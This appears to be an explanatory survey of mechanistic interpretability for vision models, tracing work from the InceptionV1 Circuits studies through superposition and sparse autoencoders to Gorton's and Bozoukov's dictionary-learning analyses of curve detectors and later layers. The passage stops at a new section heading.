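# Mechanistic interpretability of vision models with dictionary learning since 2023

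## What the study of InceptionV1 left open, and the methods that followed

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained neural network does by working out which properties of the input each internal part responds to and how the parts combine to produce an output. The field's first detailed work was on image classifiers. In 2020 and 2021, a group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, published Circuits, a series of articles in the online journal Distill that was nearly all about one classifier, InceptionV1. They went through the network neuron by neuron, worked out what several thousand neurons detect, and in a few places identified an algorithm directly from the weights.

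The Circuits articles also left most of the network unexplained. Researchers now study vision models with sparse autoencoders, attribution, and automated searches for circuits. These tools were developed mostly in work on language models, and researchers began applying them to images around 2024. They are easiest to understand as responses to specific difficulties that the Circuits researchers encountered and usually recorded.

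### The network and the project

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Its layers slide small filters, each a block of weights, across the image and record how strongly each position matches. One filter's results across all positions form a channel, which counts as one neuron. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced the design in *Going deeper with convolutions*. Under the team name GoogLeNet, they entered it in that year's ImageNet competition, where it set a new standard for sorting photographs into 1,000 classes.

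The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through three ordinary convolutional layers, then nine "Inception modules". Each module runs several branches on the same input, with filters that cover 1 by 1, 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 positions and a further branch that keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. It then joins the results into one list of channels. A ReLU, an operation that sets negative numbers to zero, follows each convolution. The grid of positions shrinks and the number of channels grows through the network, from 28 by 28 positions with 480 channels after the second module to 7 by 7 with 1,024 after the last. The network then averages each channel over all positions, and a final layer computes a score for each class from the resulting 1,024 numbers. The network is 22 layers deep, counting only layers with weights.

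InceptionV1 was an old model by 2020, and its size was part of its appeal. According to Distill's introduction to the series, it had around 10,000 neurons, which was "still on a scale that a group effort could attack", and the plan was to look at every one.

Researchers studying InceptionV1 relied mainly on two tools in their daily work. Feature visualisation starts from a meaningless image and adjusts the pixels, step by step, so that a chosen neuron fires more. Anything that appears in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so the image is evidence of what causes the neuron to fire. The other tool is to collect the ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most. These dataset examples show which real images the neuron responds to, and they can reveal a second kind of stimulus that the optimised image missed. With both tools, a researcher can find a plausible label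 for a neuron within seconds. However, both focus on extreme activations, which make up a very small share of a neuron's activity.

With these tools the team sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families. The first layer holds mostly edge filters and colour-contrast detectors. The next layers detect lines and tiny curves, then small circles and triangles. The fifth layer includes detectors for boundaries and fur, and crude ones for very small heads. The team described many of the families as categories of convenience, and it spent only a few minutes on some neurons.

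Naming the neurons made it possible to interpret the weights between them. The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. For each pair of input and output channels, the weights form a small grid, such as five by five. The grid is meaningless without names for both neurons, so Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, put a feature visualisation beside each grid as a kind of automatic variable name. Where a narrow layer sat between two wider ones, they multiplied the two sets of weights together and examined the product, which they called expanded weights.

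### Curve detectors, the best-tested case

Researchers applied the method most thoroughly to a family of ten neurons in mixed3b, the fifth layer of the catalogue. Each neuron responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels at its own preferred orientation. The network was trained only to name the objects in photographs, not to find curves. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening essay of the series, gave seven arguments that these neurons are curve detectors.

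Four of the arguments concern the neurons' behaviour. Images optimised to excite a neuron turn into curves. Photographs that excite it strongly contain curves at the right orientation, and those that excite it moderately contain flatter or tilted ones. Artificial drawings of curves also excite the neurons, while straight lines and sharp corners produce little response. When the team rotated a photograph, one detector's activation fell as that of the next detector in the family rose.

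The other three concern the connections between neurons. A curve detector gets much of its input from smaller curve detectors in the previous layer. The weights on those connections lie along an arc, with positive weights where a small curve would form part of the larger one and negative weights for small curves that bend the opposite way. Neurons in the next layer that use the curve detectors' output detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, all of which contain curves. Finally, the team built a replacement for the curve detectors by hand.

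That replacement, the result people remember, comes from *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021). The team wrote down the algorithm as they understood it: edge filters build lines and small curves, which build larger curves. They then set all the weights of an artificial network to follow it, without copying the trained weights. A short Python program filled in about 50,000 parameters for hundreds of neurons across five layers. The artificial neurons approximated the trained ones on drawn curves of many radii and orientations, but lacked their tolerance of colour and texture. This seems the hardest of the seven arguments to explain away, because a mistaken account of the algorithm would be unlikely to produce a working detector. But it shows only that the algorithm is enough for clean drawings, and the trained neurons might also do other things.

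A check on natural images was less conclusive. Cammarata sorted over 800 image crops by hand for one of the ten neurons, without seeing the activations. Strong activations closely matched clear curves, but they are very rare, because the neuron fires in only 11% of cases and then usually weakly. When the team weighted each activation level by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. The team considered this figure conservative and attributed the remainder to labelling errors and noise. Attribution images did reveal faint curves that Cammarata had overlooked. Still, some doubt remained about even the most closely studied neuron in the network. The team had expected to spend a week on the whole family, but it took months.

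### Five gaps

The project left problems unsolved in five areas: mixed neurons, coverage, tracing, testing and transfer. Its researchers described most of these problems in their own articles and talks.

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in a later layer, mixed4e, that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked that its optimised images contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car bodies, rather than something subtle that cats and cars share. Such polysemantic neurons make weights very hard to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which cannot be examined separately. Olah and colleagues called this a major challenge and hoped that someone would learn to "unfold" a network into pure features.

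In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reported that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision. The team itself judged which neurons counted as understood. If early vision means the 1,056 catalogued neurons, about 850 of the 3,000 are there, and the team understood about a quarter of the neurons in the deeper layers, where the network goes from detecting shapes to detecting objects. The series reached the network's last layer with *Weight Banding* (2021), but that article describes a uniform pattern of stripes in the layer's weights, not what its neurons detect.

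The team traced few circuits, and no article followed one decision all the way from the pixels of a photograph to its class. The curve circuit in *Zoom In* spans two layers. A circuit for dog heads spans four, with one pathway for heads facing left and a mirror-image pathway for heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to both orientations. The hand-built curve detectors start from the pixels but stop at curves, early in the network. The one link to the final classification came from Olah, who reported that deleting the detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that face right.

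Reading weights by hand would have made that very hard anyway. Voss and colleagues generally looked at the largest weights and acknowledged that they did not know how much the many small ones mattered. They also found a case where expanded weights mislead. A boundary detector fires where texture changes between fine and coarse, in either direction. Multiplying the weights through two layers makes the two cases cancel, so the detector appears unconnected to fine-texture neurons that it depends on.

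Of the gaps that remain, researchers agree least on how to fill the one in testing. Each of the seven arguments supports a label, but none produces a number that can be compared across neurons or added up over a layer. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the field had no shared way of evaluating such work. Some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues favoured the standard of the natural sciences, under which a claim about a small circuit should predict what happens when someone edits the weights. That standard is sensible for one circuit, but it doesn't measure how much of a network a set of explained circuits covers. They also allowed that even their arguments about curve detectors could not rule out a response to some rare second stimulus. In the talk, Olah proposed fully understanding InceptionV1 as a challenge for the field and then asked, "How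 would you even formalize this?"

Finally, nearly all of this concerns one network. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors, and a second family of detectors that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, in three other classifiers (AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). But they called this evidence "anecdotal", and all three are also convolutional networks. *Image Model Interpretability*, an undated list of research problems, lists as an open question which of the Circuits techniques would carry over to ResNet or to vision transformers.

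### Superposition

*Zoom In* already offered a possible reason why one neuron can respond to unrelated things. In the layer mixed4c, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs, and has no dedicated car neuron. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They suggested that it frees neurons for other purposes, and that later layers can still separate the two signals because cars and dogs seldom appear at the same place in a picture.

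*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) made the idea precise. The paper treats a layer's activations as a vector with one coordinate per neuron. It assumes that each feature has its own direction in that space, and that the vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but if the directions may be slightly off perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with *n*. A network can then represent far more features than it has neurons, but the features interfere with each other, so when one is active, others appear faintly active too. Since features outnumber neurons, most neurons have to take part in representing several.

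Their main demonstration uses a toy network that compresses five features of differing importance into two numbers and then recovers them through a ReLU. If the features are present most of the time, the network stores the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. If each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. If each is absent 90% of the time, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

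When five features are represented by the directions of a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) and the two farther features read −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative offset can remove the 0.31 readings, though it also weakens the active feature's reading. The scheme fails when neighbouring features are active together and their errors add up. Sparsity matters so much to the superposition hypothesis because rare features are seldom active at the same time.

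Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and there are at least two complications. First, a mixed neuron doesn't prove superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, gave a counterexample with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each requiring a different prediction. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the model has to guess among three the rest of the time, and its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the model always guesses between two, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Second, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated shape than a single direction, although sparse methods can still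 pick out their local structure.

### Sparse autoencoders

Dictionary learning assumes that activations are sums of a few hidden directions and tries to recover those directions from the activations alone. The version that became popular is the sparse autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues preferred it to more powerful algorithms partly because it scales to very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might find features the network cannot use.

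A sparse autoencoder is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. Write *x* for the activation vector. The encoder computes a list of feature activations

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

where E is a matrix of weights and b and c are offsets. The list *f* is usually several times longer than *x*, and because of the ReLU most of its entries can be exactly zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

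x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each dᵢ is a direction of length one. A feature, in this setting, is one such direction together with its activation. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstructed activation. The second, the L1 penalty, penalizes the total amount of feature activation, and λ sets its weight. The autoencoder is trained only on a large sample of the original network's activations, without labels, and training leaves that network unchanged.

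Take two neurons that read (1.2, 1.6). One dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are simply the two neurons. It rebuilds the activation exactly with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, at a penalty of 2.8. Another dictionary contains the single direction (0.6, 0.8). It also rebuilds the activation exactly, with strength 2, at a penalty of 2. The error is zero both times, so the penalty settles the matter in favour of one feature that runs across both neurons. (The directions must have length one. Otherwise training could double every direction, halve every strength and cut the penalty without finding anything.)

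The penalty can also favor directions that the network may not use. If the two neurons were in fact separate detectors, one for red and one for round, and the image showed a tomato, a dictionary with spare capacity would still lower its penalty by adding a "red and round" direction. This happens because the penalty rewards short descriptions of the data. Only an experiment on the network can show whether it uses that direction.

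As a second side effect, L1 shrinks every active feature. In the same example, with the one direction (0.6, 0.8) at strength *f*, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2. If λ is 0.4, the autoencoder settles on a strength of 1.8 instead of 2 and rebuilds (1.08, 1.44) instead of (1.2, 1.6). *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) states that recorded strengths therefore systematically understate how far a feature is present.

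The TopK variant removes the penalty and trains only to minimize squared error. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) had the encoder keep the *k* largest feature activations and set the rest to zero. If the encoder scores all three directions from the example by their match with (1.2, 1.6), the scores are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. With *k* equal to 1, it keeps only the third direction and reconstructs the activation without shrinkage. The researcher also sets the number of active features directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. At equal sparsity, TopK reconstructed activations better than the L1 version, and the advantage grew with the size of the autoencoder.

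Features can also die. If a feature stops ranking among the top *k*, training stops updating it and it may never recover. L1 autoencoders have dead features too. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features trained on GPT-4 by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a secondary objective that trains dead features to reconstruct the leftover error.

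None of this shows how good a dictionary is. Bricken and colleagues looked for some time for a single measure of quality and found none satisfactory. Reconstruction accuracy is not enough, because a dictionary with a separate direction for every possible activation would reconstruct perfectly and explain nothing. A better test is to put the reconstructed activations back into the network and measure how much worse it performs, but the result depends on the comparison. When Gao and colleagues did this with their largest autoencoder, it scored 98.2% against the usual baseline, which is to remove the activations altogether. Removing them does so much damage that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. By a stricter measure, GPT-4 running on the reconstructed activations performed only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Dictionary learning therefore left the testing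 gap open, though researchers now had measurements to debate.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks without mixed neurons from the start. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, they still got neurons with several meanings, for the reason shown in their counterexample. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, likewise describes engineering such networks as difficult and perhaps impractical with present computing power.

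### Vision transformers, the residual stream and CLIP

Most of the newer work is on a different kind of network, the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into square patches and treats them as a sequence, much as a language model treats the words of a sentence. A common version divides a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each into a vector of 768 numbers, and adds one more vector, the class token, to gather information about the whole image. The layers then alternate between attention, which combines information from all positions in proportions computed for each image, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Because any patch can affect any other within one layer, by an amount that varies with the image, there is no fixed five-by-five grid of weights to inspect as there is in InceptionV1.

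Each of these operations reads a position's current vector and adds its own result to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. In a model with twelve layers, the final vector at a position is the starting vector plus 24 contributions, so a researcher can measure how much each one pushed the result towards a given class. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could scramble the stream's coordinates with any invertible matrix, undo the scrambling in the weights that read from the stream, and have a model that behaves identically. Nothing therefore ties a feature to a single coordinate, and it would make little sense to study the stream neuron by neuron, as the Circuits team studied InceptionV1. (This argument doesn't apply to the hidden layers of the MLPs, because their activation functions act on each coordinate separately.) Researchers first have to find the directions in the stream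 that correspond to features, and they use dictionary learning to do this.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, combines an image model, often a ViT, with a text model. Both map their inputs to vectors in the same space. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images from the internet so that each image's vector is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user gives the text model a phrase for each candidate class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat") and picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the image's. The list of classes can therefore change without retraining. Researchers can also compare a direction inside the image model with words, provided they first map it into the shared space. A close match to a word is a hypothesis about what the direction does, and it needs the same checks as any other label.

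### Patching and attribution

A dictionary supplies candidate parts, but finding out which of them matter for a given output requires intervening on the network. The basic experiment is activation patching. Researchers run the model on a photograph of a dog and on one of a cat, and store the internal activations. They then run the dog photograph again, but replace the activation of one unit with its value from the cat run and recompute everything downstream. The unit can be a neuron, a dictionary feature or a whole layer. If the score for "dog" falls sharply, the decision depended on something that unit carried. If the score barely changes, either the unit did not matter for this pair of images or other units compensated. Researchers sometimes insert zero or an average value instead, and this choice can change the result, since the unit may never be zero in normal use.

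The same operation can test a whole circuit. Researchers replace everything outside the proposed circuit and measure how much of the original behaviour remains. This share is called the circuit's faithfulness. The Circuits articles had no comparable measure.

Patching is expensive, because every unit needs its own run. The residual stream of the ViT described above has 197 positions and 768 coordinates, which over twelve layers makes about 1.8 million values for a single image. Gradients offer a shortcut. The gradient of the output with respect to a unit is the rate at which the output would change if the unit's activation moved slightly, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all units together. The estimated effect of a patch is then

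effect ≈ (new activation − old activation) × gradient

If the new activation is zero, the unit's contribution is its activation times its gradient. A unit with activation 10 and gradient 0.01 contributes 0.1, while a unit with activation 2 and gradient 0.8 contributes 1.6, sixteen times as much. A researcher who ranked units by activation, as one does when collecting dataset examples, would wrongly have picked the first.

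The gradient shortcut assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the old activation and the new one, which may not be true. Suppose an output rises with a unit's activation up to 3 and then stays flat. At an activation of 10, the gradient is zero, so the estimated contribution is also zero, yet removing the unit would undo the entire rise. Averaging the gradient over several points between the old and new values corrects much of this error with modest extra computation. Researchers usually screen many units with gradients, then confirm the important ones by actual patching.

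### From language models back to vision

Some of the researchers who studied InceptionV1 went on to work on language models, and the methods used there were later applied to vision models. Chris Olah, who led the Circuits work at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic and co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*. Gabriel Goh, who co-wrote *Zoom In* with Olah, also co-wrote OpenAI's paper on TopK autoencoders. They continued to work on a problem found in InceptionV1, that a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity*, though about language models, opens with the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

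Two papers in the autumn of 2023 started the surge of work on dictionary learning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that dictionary features were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods, and that finding them took orders of magnitude less computation than training the original models. A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues published a study of a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on eight billion activations and closely examined one set of 4,096 features. By June 2024, Gao and colleagues had trained a dictionary of 16 million features on activations from GPT-4.

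In the same month, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers that the Distill team had catalogued by hand, and found curve detectors missing from their catalogue. During the rest of 2024 and in 2025, other groups trained dictionaries on CLIP and other vision transformers, and some began to link features in different layers into circuits.

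## Finding InceptionV1's missing curve detectors with sparse autoencoders

Liv Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* tests sparse autoencoders on a model whose early neurons had already been studied. The Distill team had sorted all 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers into families and had spent months on one family, the curve detectors. Most people who train a sparse autoencoder have no such work to check its features against. A sparse autoencoder that works on images should find those curve detectors again and, ideally, make sense of neurons that the team could not label.

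### How Gorton trained the dictionaries

Gorton trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on each of the five layers. The dictionary has twice as many features as the activations have coordinates for the first layer, four times as many for the next two, and eight times as many for mixed3a and mixed3b. Gorton let the directions take any length, but multiplied each feature's activation by that length when computing the penalty, so that lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations would not lower it. The training data came from ImageNet photographs, with ten positions sampled from each. Training ran to 5 billion activations, but it went over the data about 500 times, so only about ten million of them were different.

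Most positions in a photograph show background and produce small activations, so Gorton saved computing power by sampling training positions in proportion to the size of their activation. The dictionaries should therefore fit the busy parts of a picture better than the plain ones, which probably does little harm in a search for curves.

The other shortcut, which was more serious, was to train only on the 3 by 3 branch of mixed3a and the 5 by 5 branch of mixed3b rather than on all the branches of each module. An article in the Circuits series had found curve detectors concentrated in mixed3b's 5 by 5 branch, and Gorton expected each feature to be in the branch with the most suitable filter size. In a later version of the paper, Gorton trained a dictionary on all of mixed3b and measured how much of each feature's positive weight fell on neurons of the 5 by 5 branch. The share ranged from almost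 nothing to about 80%, and many features seemed to spread over several branches. Curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch, so the main result still holds. But a dictionary trained on one branch cannot properly recover a feature that also uses neurons in another, a limitation Gorton acknowledges.

Comparing dictionary features with the Distill catalogue only makes sense if both describe the same network. Gorton checked the PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 against the original and corrected one normalisation step that differed enough to change the model's behaviour significantly. To label features, Gorton used feature visualisation and dataset examples, as the Distill team had, but drew the examples from ten equal bands between zero and the feature's maximum activation. Each label therefore had to fit moderate responses as well as extreme ones.

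### Curves at orientations that no neuron covered

The main test reuses an experiment from *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020). Photographs don't come with labels for the orientation and radius of their curves, so the team drew curves, systematically varying both, and recorded how strongly each neuron responded. The most effective drawings raised a neuron's activation 24 standard deviations above its average on ordinary images.

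A radial tuning plot summarises the results for a whole family. The angle is the orientation of the drawn curve and the distance from the centre is the neuron's response, so each detector appears as a petal pointing towards its preferred orientation. The petals of the ten curve neurons in mixed3b leave two large gaps at the top of the plot and smaller ones at the bottom, so they don't cover every orientation. These gaps seem to conflict with the claim elsewhere in *Curve Detectors* that the family spans all orientations. Part of the paper's explanation is that the layer also contains "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves at two very different orientations.

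Gorton ran the same drawings through the network and plotted dictionary features instead of neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations in the gaps between those neurons, and these are the missing curve detectors of the paper's title.

A dictionary built from neurons can detect a curve that no single neuron picks out. Suppose one neuron fires for curves at twelve o'clock and five o'clock, and another fires for curves at five o'clock and eight o'clock. An encoder that subtracts the second neuron's activation from the first's gets 1 for a curve at twelve, 0 for a curve at five and −1 for a curve at eight. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, which leaves a detector that fires only for twelve o'clock. The numbers are invented, but the superposition hypothesis predicts this kind of arrangement, and it would explain why the Distill team,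 looking at one neuron at a time, saw a gap.

It is unclear how complete the new family is. Gorton plotted a subset of the new detectors and wrote that they fill "several" gaps, without counting them or measuring how much of the circle is still uncovered. Some of the extra detectors may also be a product of the L1 penalty. Because the penalty favours one direction over two neurons that fire together, a dictionary with spare features would tend to add a direction for curves halfway between those that two neighbouring neurons detect, whether or not later layers treat it as separate. One could equally describe all the detectors as samples from a single continuous feature. The L1 explanation is weaker for the large gaps, because the ten curve neurons barely respond there and most of the signal has to come from other neurons.

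### Taking mixed neurons apart

Gorton also examined neurons that the Distill team had found difficult. One is conv2d1/n/44 (*n* for neuron), neuron 44 in the second layer, which the team had been unable to put in any family. The dictionary splits it into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, features for colour contrast, and complex Gabor features, which respond to an edge at a given angle regardless of its exact position or which side is darker. The neuron is the largest component of one of the gradient features, conv2d1/f/196 (*f* for dictionary feature), which looks reasonably consistent across the whole range of activation levels.

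A split in mixed3b is harder to judge. Neuron 376 responds to boundaries, most strongly to those with fur on one side. The dictionary appears to divide it into a general boundary detector and a detector for fur boundaries at the same orientation. The network may represent these separately, or the fur-boundary feature may be a by-product of the sparsity penalty, like the "red and round" direction in the tomato example. Images that activate the feature can't show which explanation is correct.

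Gorton found that mixed3b/n/359, one of the double curve neurons, decomposes mainly into three features. Two are ordinary curve detectors, one for each orientation, as one would expect if the neuron belonged to two features in superposition. The third is a double curve detector much like the original neuron.

Gorton suspected that the remaining double feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with higher L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the double feature's maximum activation fell while those of the two single-curve features increased. A higher penalty normally shrinks every feature's activation, so the increase suggests that the single-curve features took over activation that the weaker penalty had left with the double feature. If so, the double feature comes from the training settings, and the network itself has only the two single-curve features.

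This is decent evidence about one neuron, but it doesn't show where to set the penalty. The default setting produced a feature that is probably spurious, while a much higher penalty can drop weak features and make the dictionary more likely to merge ones that occur together. Gorton did not report what else changed at higher penalties, or how accurately any of the dictionaries reconstructed the layer. The right answer was also easy to guess, because the Distill team had already described the neuron as probably polysemantic and single curve detectors are the best-documented features in the network. A researcher who found an odd double feature in a less familiar layer would have no such hint, and might well accept it as real.

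### Do clearer pictures mean real features?

Gorton describes the paper as a "very early report" made up of examples. The examples seemed to Gorton to represent a general trend, but the paper doesn't try to establish that systematically. Doing so would require scoring the interpretability of every neuron and every dictionary feature in a layer.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues had published such a score eight months before Gorton's paper, in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023). For any direction in a layer, they took the five images that activate it most and computed the average similarity between pairs of them. Five images of similar texture get a high score, while a mixture of cars and cats gets a low one. They mainly measured similarity by comparing how a second trained network responds to the two images.

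Klindt and colleagues checked this approach against experiments in which people saw images that strongly and weakly activate a neuron, then guessed which of two new images would also activate it. A simple model based on the similarity measure predicted people's choices reasonably well in early layers, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but less well in later layers. They therefore concentrated on an early layer with 256 neurons in a ResNet50 trained to sort small photographs into ten classes.

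Directions that combine neurons scored better than individual neurons, but k-means scored better than the sparse autoencoder. K-means is a much cruder method that sorts activations into groups and uses the centre of each group as a direction. Its average score was −0.0159, against −0.0188 for the best autoencoder (higher is better, and the units are arbitrary). This doesn't show that k-means finds truer features. The score somewhat favours k-means, because directions score higher when their top images are similar, and k-means groups inputs that the network treats alike. The autoencoder also trained on only 50,000 activations, each averaged over a whole image.

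A control experiment in the same paper matters more for Gorton's results. Klindt and colleagues repeated the analysis on an untrained network with random weights and found that combined directions were already clearer than single neurons. Training changed the best predictor of the network's responses from colour to class labels. But the untrained network had learned no features for a dictionary to recover from superposition. Photographs have a lot of structure, and some of it survives passing through random filters, so a tidy set of example images can't by itself show that training built a feature.

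Most of Gorton's examples rest on example images and feature visualisations, and the paper includes no untrained control. The evidence for the curve detectors is stronger because Gorton tested them with controlled drawings and they fit a family that the Distill team had already traced through the weights. But nobody removed one of the new curve features to check whether the circle and spiral detectors in the next layer got worse. Gorton's dictionaries help a good deal with the problem of mixed neurons in early vision but do little to solve the problem of testing the features they find.

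### Finding families automatically

The Distill team acknowledged that its families were partly a matter of judgement. Many of them consist of one pattern at several orientations, which suggests a way to find them without relying on human judgement. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) is based on this idea.

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a dictionary that covers several sets of activations at once, such as those of different layers. Each feature has one activation but a separate direction in every set. Gorton used a single layer, mixed3b, and made the sets from 32 versions of the same picture, consisting of 16 rotations spaced 22.5 degrees apart and a mirror image of each.

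The encoder receives only the layer's activation at one position in the original picture. The decoder uses the encoder's features to predict the activation at the corresponding position in all 32 versions. The loss is the sum of the squared errors of all 32 predictions plus an L1 penalty. Gorton sampled only positions inside a circle because rotation moves part of the picture near the edges out of the frame.

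Each feature's direction therefore consists of 32 blocks, one per version of the picture. For a feature that detects a curve opening upwards, the first block describes the layer's response to that curve, and the fifth describes its response to the curve after a quarter turn. A feature for the same curve opening sideways should contain the same blocks, shifted by four places. To compare two features, Gorton tried all 32 rotations and reflections of the blocks and kept the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. A high value means the two features probably detect the same pattern in different orientations.

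Gorton then used UMAP, an algorithm that places similar items near each other on a flat map, to plot all the features by these similarities. They formed distinct clusters that largely correspond to the families in the Distill catalogue. Some clusters are also ordered internally, such as one Gorton labelled "divots and corners", which is arranged by angularity and curvature. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b gave a map with visible structure among the curve detectors but much vaguer borders between families.

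The comparison somewhat favors the crosscoder, because its similarity measure counts rotated and mirrored copies as near-identical, while the map for the ordinary autoencoder used plain cosine similarity, which keeps them apart. Some of the improvement must come from this difference, and Gorton gives no score for how well either map separates the families. Still, a procedure with no access to the catalogue arrived at similar groups, which makes the families seem less like groupings that people chose for convenience.

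The blocks within one feature also show its symmetry. Gorton compared every block with every other for three features of decreasing curvature. The rotated blocks of a curve detector match again only after a full 360-degree turn, while those of a line detector also match after 180 degrees, because a line looks the same upside down. Anyone who knew what the two features detect could have predicted this, but the comparison requires only the dictionary, so a researcher could also use it on a feature that nobody has managed to name.

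Gorton applied the method to only one layer and one transformation, rotation, and suggested extending it to changes of scale or hue. Rotation suits early vision particularly well because edges and curves appear at every angle. Deeper layers have features for objects such as dogs and cars, which rarely appear upside down in photographs, so these layers may contain fewer families of rotated features.

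### Dictionaries for the later layers

The Distill team had also understood the smallest share of neurons in those deeper layers. Gorton explored mixed5b, the last module before the network computes its class scores, in a 2024 blog post. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reports that Gorton found interpretable features behind polysemantic neurons there, along with a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b. The later version of *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* includes a preliminary measurement showing that a small fraction of mixed5b features sit mostly in the 5 by 5 branch. Most are spread more widely, so the shortcut that worked for curve detectors would work badly at the end of the network.

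Bozoukov studied the five modules in between, mixed4a to mixed4e, using TopK autoencoders trained on whole layers. Each dictionary has 16 times as many features as the layer has neurons, and 32 of them are active at a time. To limit dead features, Bozoukov used the transpose of the encoder as the decoder throughout training. Each autoencoder trained on about a billion activations, taken from the ten positions in every image where the activation was largest. This excluded positions with weaker activations, which Gorton's method could still sample.

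To see whether branches specialise in these layers as they do in mixed3b, Bozoukov measured how much of each feature's weight lies on the neurons of a given branch, then looked at what the most concentrated features respond to. In the 5 by 5 branch of mixed4a, they respond to complex geometric shapes, as the Distill team had guessed. In the same branch of mixed4b, they respond mostly to animals in a particular pose or position, such as facing left or standing on the right of the picture. That branch has a mixture of pose features and more general animal features in mixed4c, and features for particular kinds of animal, including dog breeds, in mixed4d and mixed4e. Colour features in mixed4d tend to lie in the 1 by 1 branch.

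That progression is plausible, but some of the features described as "specialised" are only fairly weakly so. Bozoukov counts a feature in mixed4c as belonging to the 5 by 5 branch with about 40% of its weight there, and many animal features in mixed4d have between 40% and 60%. The 5 by 5 branch is one of the smaller ones, so those shares could still be well above what an even spread would give, but much of each feature's weight is in other branches. Bozoukov selects examples to illustrate a trend and does not try to classify all the features in any layer, so the paper, like Gorton's, gives no figure for coverage.

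Bozoukov's most interesting result is a small circuit across three layers. In mixed4b, one feature responds to animals facing left and another to animals facing right. Both feed into a single feature in mixed4c, which connects to three features in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dog legs. The first half of the circuit closely resembles the dog-head circuit in *Zoom In*, which also has separate left and right pathways. If the result holds up, dictionary features can extend that style of analysis to layers where polysemantic neurons had made it very difficult.

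Bozoukov describes the circuit's middle feature inconsistently, once as a detector of animal faces and once as a detector of animals near the bottom of the picture. The paper outlines two ways to find connections between features. One multiplies the directions of two features by the weights between their layers, as the Distill team did with neurons. The other finds the activation vector most related to a feature, removes it, looks for the vector in the next layer that changes most, and picks the feature closest to that vector. Removing an entire vector also removes every other feature active at that position, so those features may cause most of the change. Bozoukov gives no connection strengths and does not test whether the circuit affects how the network classifies a dog.

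## Treating InceptionV1's curve detectors as one continuous feature

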